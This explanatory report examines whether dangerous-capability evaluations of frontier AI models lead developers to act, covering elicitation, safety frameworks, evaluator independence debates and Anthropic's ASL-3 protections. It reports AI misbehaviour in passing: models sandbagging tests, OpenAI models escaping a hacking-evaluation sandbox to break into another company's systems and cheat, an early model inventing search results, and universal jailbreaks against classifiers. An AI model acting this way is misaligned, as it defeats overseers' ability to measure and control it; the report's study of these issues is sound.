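# Do dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models lead to action?

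## How a test result is supposed to lead to action

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it tends to do so in ordinary use. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers don't design these models' abilities one by one. The abilities emerge from training, so developers learn what a new model can do largely by trying it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for systematic testing, listed nine abilities to look for, including hacking, acquiring weapons, manipulating people and building new AI systems. It addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

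A test result improves safety only if someone acts on it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted results to "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, release and security. Executives can weigh a result against a launch date if it only informs their decision, but if it is binding, they must do what was decided in advance.

Six organisations appear throughout the record. Anthropic develops the Claude models, OpenAI develops the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind develops Gemini. METR, a Californian non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, most of them done in partnership with the developer. Apollo Research, in London, tests mainly for deceptive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for hacking ability and for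 knowledge useful in chemical and biological weapons, among other things.

### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators identify a way in which a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model can do them, the result triggers an action, such as withholding the model or stopping its training until the developer has dealt with the risk. Before any action, somebody also has to compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will act.

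The claim that "AI might help with bioweapons" is too vague to test. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer that uses biological weapons as its main example, narrows it to the hypothesis that a model could replace the expert adviser whom an untrained person would need to make and release such a weapon. The hypothesis specifies the person as well as the harm, which matters because a model's effect depends on what its user already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the resources needed for an attack to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has hardly any, so the same model may supply the missing rungs for one and not the other. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at the harmful task with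 the model than without it.

Nobody can run the ideal test of uplift, which would give determined amateurs a laboratory, some money and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Evaluators could instead have volunteers do similarly difficult laboratory work on a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future model, advising volunteers over chat to find out where advice helps most, and then turn the conversations into automatic tests. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes simple tests of this kind as the most common in 2024.

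A developer's choice of stand-in task, such as writing a protocol or doing the laboratory work, can decide whether it finds a large effect. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in a real laboratory, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

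The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability with better prompts, extra software tools, further training and repeated attempts. They also try to remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, because they can't judge its ability from a refusal and a determined attacker may find a way around it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for testing every model in two versions, one that never refuses and one with the protections customers will get. They found that companies rarely reported results for both.

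Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold usually takes judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records, for instance, that under OpenAI's framework a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Someone has to judge whether a set of test scores amounts to meaningful assistance, and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model. A few companies avoid this problem by setting their thresholds as scores on particular tests, but these thresholds work only if the scores reflect how dangerous the model is.

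### Why developers act on "cannot rule out"

When a model completes a task under controlled conditions, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The first result had therefore understated the model's ability.

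High scores can mislead too. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, so its score reflects memory and will not carry over to new problems. Success at a stand-in task also does not by itself show that the model can do the real one. Careful test design can reduce these problems, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of care can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which is known as "sandbagging". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, note that experiments have produced sandbagging and that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

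The standard way to argue that a model is safe enough is to test it on a task that is easier than the real harmful activity and that anyone capable of the activity would have to be able to do. If the model fails this task despite serious elicitation, it presumably cannot do the harmful activity either, so the developer rules the capability out. This conclusion could be wrong if there is a way to cause the harm that doesn't require the ability tested, or if the elicitation was poor.

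The argument also stops working as models improve. Once a model passes the easy task, the developer can no longer cite the test as a reason to believe the model is safe. But passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the task is easier than causing the harm. The developer can then run harder and more expensive tests, or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the precautionary option in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

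Given what tests can show, it is sensible to act when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Some of the models this rule catches will be harmless, and their users will face needless restrictions. The developer must also decide how much doubt is too much. Many frameworks try to build in a buffer by triggering the response when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes a gap between the warning signs and the danger, and that nobody can measure the gap or be sure it exists. If a warning sign and a dangerous ability have a common cause, they could appear together. On their view, developers should act no later than a bad result, and may have needed to act earlier.

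### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a given threshold, the developer will take a given step. The form appeals partly because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, since the second group expects to do little beyond the testing. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's worked example, the "if" is a model able to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting advice on such weapons, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

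Theft matters because anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

Companies collect such promises in safety frameworks, published documents that set out thresholds and responses. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a framework in 2025. Meta's framework, in the version they describe, is unusually simple: Meta would release a moderate-risk model with suitable protections, not release a high-risk one, and stop developing a critical-risk one. Others allow more discretion. Naver, a South Korean company, may either restrict a risky system to authorised users or withhold it, depending on the use.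 The frameworks also change over time. The survey of February 2026 describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for released models. Nine named capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. Without good elicitation, tests may not show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company would then not take the action it promised.

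It is unclear whether the promises work. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside checks on compliance remain limited and there is no standard external audit. The frameworks also generally lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that AI companies had kept some of their voluntary commitments and neglected others.

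### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do if someone, or the model itself, sets out to do it. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it exceeds its instructions, misreports its actions or resists being switched off. A perfectly obedient model with expert knowledge of viruses is dangerous if a murderer uses it, while a disobedient model with few skills is mostly a nuisance. Dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour can also occur together, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from the closed environment of a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test.

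A decision about release needs evidence of both a model's abilities and its behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues argue, a company might safely offer it through a service the company controls, but should not publish its weights. If the model has the abilities and refuses poorly, the company should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve. A model without the abilities may be safe to release even if it refuses nothing, though its successor may not be.

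Behaviour tests, like capability tests, are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, and the imbalance is probably greater. Some evaluators use "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. A model that does harm in one has shown a bad tendency, but a model that doesn't may either be well behaved or have recognised the trap. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent shutdown. Evaluators therefore need to watch behaviour across many settings, whereas a single success can establish a capability. Companies have also tied most of their advance promises to capabilities, so they often have no agreed response to a bad result on a behaviour test.

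### The possible responses

A developer that receives a worrying result has a range of options, here in rough order from weakest to strongest.

1. Publish the result, typically in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and change nothing else.
2. Add safeguards and release the model anyway. These include training it to refuse, running classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests), monitoring users and guarding the weights more closely.
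3. Restrict access, so that only vetted customers or partners can use the model or its most dangerous abilities.
4. Withhold release. The company's own staff may go on using the model, which developers call internal deployment.
5. Halt training until the developer has met some stated condition, such as better security.
6. Comply with a legal order or requirement that the developer is not free to drop.

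The order is only approximate. Heavy safeguards can cost more than a short delay, and the law could in principle require any of the other responses. California's SB 53, for example, requires transparency about safety frameworks. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest intermediate options, such as changing the training method or settling for a smaller model. They advise companies not to promise investors a release date, so that a delay remains possible if a test goes badly.

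This report compares the cases that follow by how far along this list the response went and who made the decision. Who decided matters because a company that chose to stop can also choose to start again. Outside evaluators such as METR can report what they find, but they do not control the release. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for others to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

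## The argument over whether testing helps when nobody has to respond

The people who first tested models for dangerous capabilities had no power to stop a release but still hoped to be useful. Beth Barnes explained how in a 2023 talk, when she led ARC Evals, the project that became METR. She described two ways a company might build a catastrophic AI system without intending to. Its staff might wrongly believe the system is safe, or they might know it is risky and go ahead because they expect a rival to do something dangerous anyway.

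Tests that identify dangerous systems would make a developer less likely to release one by mistake. If the tests are specific enough, competing developers could also agree in advance on what each will do at a given result, so that none of them has to fear losing the market by being careful. Avoiding mistakes requires only an honest developer and a good test, but reducing competitive pressure also requires developers to make such an agreement and keep it.

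### The plan in 2023

Barnes's team had started with a single threshold, which was whether anyone could get a model, with extra training if necessary, to copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. She chose it because many plausible routes to disaster include a stage where a model spreads across the internet and becomes hard to switch off.

To test for this, the team wrote a small program that let a language model run commands on a server and assign subtasks to new copies of itself. They then tested the model on parts of the larger job, such as setting up a new server or writing a convincing scam message. In one task, the model had to find and improve a piece of the program that controlled it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, searched the code for the relevant lines, found nothing, and then summarized matches that did not exist.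 It also tended to delete all the files on its server. Barnes concluded that it could not replicate itself. She added that its incompetence was the only reason to feel safe, because it had not refused to try.

She acknowledged the tests' drawbacks. People had to play the scam victims and judge whether the model had succeeded, which made the tests expensive and partly subjective. She wasn't much troubled by the expense, since a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a possibly catastrophic system could afford a few percent more to check it. She was more concerned about subjectivity, because a rule that depends on a test shouldn't depend on whether the auditor likes the company. She also worried that evaluators might speed up dangerous work by showing what models could do, and her team kept its techniques private by default.

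Barnes thought that any reasonable person who trusted the measurement would promise not to build something that would kill everyone, so companies should be more willing to promise this if the tests are better. In her plan, a few friendly companies would adopt a standard first, and advocates would then ask governments to make the finished standard compulsory. She hoped this might provide something like an extra year at a time when models were very capable, but she admitted that she wasn't sure exactly how.

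The part about company promises did happen. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, who directs policy at METR, describes the resulting safety frameworks as conditional red lines.

### Rules that demand action

Gabriel Alfour thinks the plan has failed and that evaluation should get no further investment. He co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI would most likely ruin everything. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he complained that most policy makers had never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, while the organisations that should have told them worried about respectability. In another essay that year, he accused evaluators of being part of the problem.

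Alfour started from Apollo Research's own account of how its work reduces risk. Apollo's first two assumptions are that regulations require independent external audits and that they require action after a worrying result. Alfour objected that no such regulation exists, so a company that learns of a danger can ignore it, and that people who could have campaigned for a law have spent their time on tests. As far as he knew, external evaluations had never forced a company to do anything, and he believed that no model had ever been blocked, postponed or constrained before release because of one.

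This claim is about tests by outsiders, so the developers that held models back in 2026 because of their own tests do not refute it. The word "constrained" is also open to dispute. Several companies voluntarily added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution against biological weapons, and those safeguards were constraints.

Readers of the essay replied that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one noted that the code of practice under the EU's act calls for external evaluation. So Alfour was too sweeping when he wrote that there was no such regulation. But a law can require a company to publish its safety framework, or even to admit outside testers, without requiring it to hold back a model that does badly. The readers' examples don't establish that any government had required companies to hold back such models. Alfour answered the most detailed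 reply only on its points about people's careers, not on its point about laws.

Other readers thought he had the order backwards, because legislators will struggle to require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. They could create an agency with broad powers and let it invent the tests later, but this takes more political support and may produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. If competent evaluators already exist, the law only has to make companies work with them.

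There is some evidence for this view. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says those frameworks provided a foundation for regulation, including in California. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much less friendly to Anthropic but also lists the idea's adoption in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a success. He adds that the policy did not create the consensus its designers hoped for.

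It is harder to settle whether the effort put into evaluations was worth the work it displaced. One critic of if-then commitments guessed that around 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans built on evaluations and conditional promises. The critic thought the people working on these plans should have told policy makers plainly that AI was advancing too fast, and pressed for measures that would take effect immediately, such as legal liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres.

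Barnes disputed how much talent METR had drawn away from other AI safety work, saying that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining. Another participant answered that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for years. The critic had not meant only technical staff, and considered generalists, entrepreneurs and good communicators a lot more valuable at the margin. A defender of the conditional approach argued that there had been almost no political appetite for slowing AI directly, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities and adding protections to match had changed what companies did.

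The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about what has become law, but that doesn't show what a few hundred people could have achieved by lobbying for something stronger.

### The burden of proof

Alfour also argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and experts still disagree about how likely this is, how soon it might happen and how to prevent it. Alfour therefore thinks a company should have to show that its research will not kill everyone before continuing it. Now, the company continues until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators can't supply proof of safety either. The UK AI Security Institute states that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

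The writer who replied to Alfour in most detail argues that evaluators did not create this situation. In common-law countries an activity is generally permitted until legislators restrict it, so people who want AI regulated have to persuade legislators, whether or not they have test results. The writer would like developers to be much more cautious, but expects a demand for an immediate halt to fail.

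The author compares AI evaluation to the early stages of American drug regulation, with evaluators doing the early work for a regulator that doesn't exist yet. At first people could sell whatever they liked as medicine. Rules accumulated during the first half of the twentieth century, and in 1962 the government greatly strengthened the Food and Drug Administration, so that manufacturers had to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it. The author credits the change to public outcry over one disaster and to earlier laws that had given officials something to build on.

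Alfour uses "burden of proof" to mean the burden of showing that a product is safe, while his critic uses it to mean the burden of persuading a legislature to act. The drug case shows that campaigners can persuade a legislature to make companies show that their products are safe, and that years of partial regulation can help them do it. The case is less reassuring about timing, because the government acted after people had been hurt. The critic concedes that AI regulation will have to go through these stages much faster, but even that may be too slow for someone who expects the first disaster to be extinction.

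Barnett and Thiergart want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and to state and justify in it the assumptions behind their evaluations. This would keep the tests but shift the burden of proof to developers. A developer claiming that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon would have to argue that its test tasks cover the plausible routes to a weapon and that its staff tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. An unconvincing argument would count against release, even if nobody had proved the model dangerous. Alfour's complaint about missing rules would still apply, because somebody would need the authority to reject the argument.

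### Who controls access

Alfour also denies that evaluators are independent. Companies decide whether and when an outside tester gets access to a model, and what confidentiality agreement the tester must sign. Insiders told him they could not criticise the companies in public without losing access. He quotes an interview in which Barnes said she would not describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight". METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something concerning.

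Alfour adds that people move between evaluators and developers. METR's leaders came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and senior staff at the UK institute had led teams at the same two companies. He accepts that a few experienced recruits from industry can be useful, but worries that evaluators who share friends, assumptions and career prospects with developers will tend to miss the same problems, and will suffer personally for harsh criticism.

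The person who drew the drug comparison thought this unfair, arguing that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, because few other people understand the business, and that it would be better to criticise what evaluators have done than whom they know. Alfour replied that he had done both. He argued that personal ties don't prove bias but make it more likely, and that outsiders have to rely on such indirect evidence because companies and their partners keep so much private. Another reader, who sympathised with him on this point, wished for a competent evaluator from entirely outside AI safety social circles.

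Both sides took evaluators' dependence on companies for access seriously, and it is probably the bigger problem. An evaluator can report every score accurately and still hesitate to advise against a release because the company may not invite it back.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries instead about evaluators' ties to political advocacy. Many evaluators share donors with policy groups that want governments to make evaluation compulsory, so opponents can portray those groups as seeking business for the evaluators. Leicht cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it reduced support for the bill. He would prefer commercial testers that stay out of politics and take instructions from government institutes or civil society.

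Barnes has since described METR's purpose as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe, and its manner as boring and neutral, meant to explain rather than persuade. She does not claim that it can stop a developer. If politicians become more willing to act later, someone will need to know what to tell them. METR's best-known measurement fits this purpose. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the podcast interview *the most important graph in ai right now*, that length was about an hour and had doubled in seven months. No company has to act when it rises. The measurement's value depends on who sees it and what they later decide, so that value is difficult to confirm and almost as difficult to refute.

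### How companies read their own results

A developer with full access to its model could use test results well even if no law required it to respond to them. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies often published strong scores and declared the model safe enough without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

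In biology, OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing its useful limit, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nonetheless placed its models just short of the threshold for giving novices meaningful help, and did not say what result would have put them over it. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet was weaker than Opus, but a weaker model could still be dangerous.

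The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. OpenAI concluded from the results that its models' hacking abilities were not dangerous, but did not say what score would have changed that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that the companies' scores were too low. Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 on the same part from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the gap. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt at each task. The score was about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts, which is closer to the situation of a user who can try a task several times and keep the best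 answer.

One reader was already reporting previously unknown software flaws that he had found with Sonnet 4, and took this as proof that the companies' hacking tests understated the model's abilities. Another defended the companies' high bar, arguing that current tests demand little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so a model can score like an expert and still be much less useful than one. If that is right, the companies may have reached sensible conclusions, even though they failed to explain how they reached them.

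Nobody can show that a company ignored a warning if the company never said what would count as one. Stein-Perlman asked companies to state how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. He also wanted some hard accountability, which he recognised would be a greater burden.

In a comment under the review, he went further and said he did not expect evaluation results to affect companies' safeguards, training or releases much in practice, partly because he considered their safety frameworks weak or vague. He could imagine the results being useful to governments but didn't really see it happening. His own review describes one exception, in which Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 than to Sonnet 4 on the basis of its tests. But he had said only that he didn't expect much effect, and adding safeguards to a model that still goes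 on sale is a fairly small effect compared with delaying its release.

### A worked example

A company that fully believes a warning may still have reason to ignore it, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model does 100 arbitrary units of harm. Pausing a release prevents any such harm but has a downside of 10 units. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 such models, the results would be as follows.

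| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If the company releases every model, the average loss per model is 5% of 100, or 5. If it pauses every model, the loss is 10. If it pauses only flagged models, it loses 10 in 13.5% of cases, which averages 1.35, and it still releases the 1% of models that are dangerous but not flagged, which adds an average of 1. The total is 2.35, so the test reduces the average loss by 2.65 compared with releasing every model. If the company releases flagged models anyway, the average loss is still 5 and the test provides no benefit.

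Of the 135 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the expected harm from releasing it is about 29.6. Pausing costs 10, so a pause is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole. But if the company bears only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, while strangers bear the rest, its own expected loss from release is about 5.9, and it will not spend 10 to avoid that. A more accurate test could change the company's decision by raising the probability that a flagged model is dangerous. At this accuracy, though, the company would have to bear at least 34% of the harm for a pause to be worthwhile to it.

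A fine of more than 4.1 for releasing a flagged model would make up the difference, if the company were sure to pay it. A public promise might too, if breaking it were embarrassing enough. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies, describes their commitments similarly. They had to make a company try hard to have its protections ready, because falling short of its own standard would look bad, but they did not have to be ironclad. *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, an essay on the game theory of testing, argues more generally that evaluation is much less useful alone than in combination with commitments, penalties or a reputation to protect.

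Barnes's worry about rivals also applies to this example. Suppose that customers would leave for a competitor during a pause, so that pausing costs the company 35 instead of 10. Even a company that bore the entire harm would then release the flagged model, since 29.6 is less than 35. Most of the extra 25 is not a loss to society, because it goes to the competitor. If the competitor had to pause after the same result, much of that extra cost would disappear. This is the argument for an agreement among developers, and it fails if only the careful ones keep the agreement. An early description of if-then commitments, quoted in the discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, included a warning that both voluntary promises and regulation might be too hard to enforce for all developers.

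The example generously assumes that evaluators know how often their test works. In reality, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, evaluators cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so nobody could reliably estimate the share of dangerous models that a test misses.

### Alarming results and reassuring ones

Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was current, thought the habit of ignoring results would do lasting damage. Frightening findings attract journalists, and a headline about a model that schemes against its users draws almost as much attention if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so half the time. Developers may not mind, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look for dramatic results, and companies have a reason to help publicise some of them. The company then releases the model, usually without anything terrible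 happening.

Leicht saw two ways to understand this. If the results reveal serious present danger, the releases are a scandal and evaluators should be demanding that they stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, as he believed, the dramatic presentation is misleading and people will discount later warnings that deserve attention. He imagined a future debate in which opponents of regulation recall that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that no harm followed.

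The worked example shows how easily this could happen even with a good test. Of the 135 flagged models, 95 are safe, so a company that ignores every flag will cause no harm about seven times in ten. Each time, the test will seem a little more prone to false alarms, even though pausing after every flag would still have been the right policy.

Leicht proposed that each evaluation lead to a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He also wanted evaluations to state clearly whether a result concerned the specific model or the general trend. Somebody other than the evaluators could make the recommendation, so that evaluators would not have to make a judgement outside their remit. Outsiders could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm. At the time, he wrote, evaluators rarely made concrete recommendations and simply supplied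 their results while the release went ahead.

Critics also dispute what alarming results mean. Leicht observed that people who already fear a behaviour focus on the model having done it, while people who don't fear it point out that the evaluators prompted it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report that criticised tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and compared them with 1970s studies in which excited researchers misread chimpanzees' signs as language. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI czar, said the report showed that the tests used a methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines". The report's criticisms of behaviour tests do not automatically apply to capability tests, such as whether a model can break into a server, but politicians who want to dismiss a capability result will probably ignore the difference.

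One reader thought Alfour had overstated his case but offered him a further argument, that reassuring results carry a different risk. The reader argued that most powerful people pay too little attention to AI and will later wish they had started sooner, and that accurately telling them a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe may leave them less worried than they ought to be.

In the worked example, a model that passes the test still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before testing. Suppose people treat a pass as proof of safety and drop other precautions, so that each dangerous model that slips through causes a loss of 200 instead of 100. If the company ignores flags, the average loss is 6, compared with 5 without the test. If the company pauses on flags, the average loss is 3.35, so the test is still well worth having. With these numbers, complacency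 makes testing harmful only when nobody acts on the flags.

The reader did not conclude that evaluators should suppress good news, and conceded that this kind of reasoning about consequences was a poor basis for deciding what to tell people. Publishing only alarming findings would also confirm what Sacks and others already suspect. It would be more useful for evaluators to say exactly what they tested and how hard they tried, so that politicians do not mistake a model's failure at a few tasks for evidence that it is harmless.

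## Biological weapons: results that brought safeguards and then release

In biology, developers have most clearly responded to worrying test results as they had promised. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs programs to carry out tasks. The companies could not rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, though they had not shown that the models could. Both models went on sale, and neither company reported a delay when it announced the safeguards.

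### Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. The company had released all its earlier models under level 2 (ASL-2), which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending their weights against opportunistic thieves. The policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic announced its move to ASL-3, it explained that it also had to apply these protections if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below this threshold.

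Anthropic chose to add the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to be sufficient, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic expected a later model to come close to the threshold and wanted practice with the safeguards before they became necessary, so it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if tests had not shown a need by then.

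In one test of Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic published the thresholds it used for this and other tests in the models' system card.

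| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet group | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules out the threshold; above 0.8 indicates it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

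Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range on the planning trial. Anthropic nonetheless considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule the threshold out, which was sensible with so few participants. The company gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both the Opus average and the internet average. If the true averages lie within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3.

The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, made less sense because no model could have reached it. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the group with the model would have scored only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gain over the internet group, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible gain was 0.75. Stein-Perlman, whose review of company reports found that they seldom justified their conclusions, called the thresholds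 for this trial and for the weapons questions absurd.

The results on the virology tasks were more concerning. These tasks required a model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and Opus 4 passed the threshold for a dangerous ability on one of them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, also found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But both models made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

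Other tests had little influence. Anthropic had set the threshold for a multiple-choice virology test at the experts' average score of 22.1%, but even Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded that, so the company no longer considered the test informative. Both new models scored slightly lower than their predecessors on the weapons questions, and Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable.

Sonnet 4 also scored above the line for ruling out the threshold on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2 after considering all the evidence. That may have been right, since Sonnet was clearly weaker than Opus on most tests. But it means that "cannot rule out" was the company's overall judgement, which an outsider could not have predicted by applying the published lines.

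Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running a human uplift trial.

### What the new level added

ASL-3 had two parts, one to stop people misusing the model and one to stop them stealing it. The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers that checked users' requests and Claude's responses, and blocked a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

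Anthropic did not try to block every dangerous fact, because much of this information is easy to find. Its advisers thought a model would help an attacker most over a long project with many questions, so the company concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's defences. Before launch, it paid outsiders to look for them in Sonnet 3.7 with the classifiers running. They and other testers found a few potentially effective ones, and Anthropic found fixes for them. Slower monitoring after the fact was meant to catch attacks that the classifiers missed. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

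Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. A frontier model's weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, and the thief might be noticed. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups.

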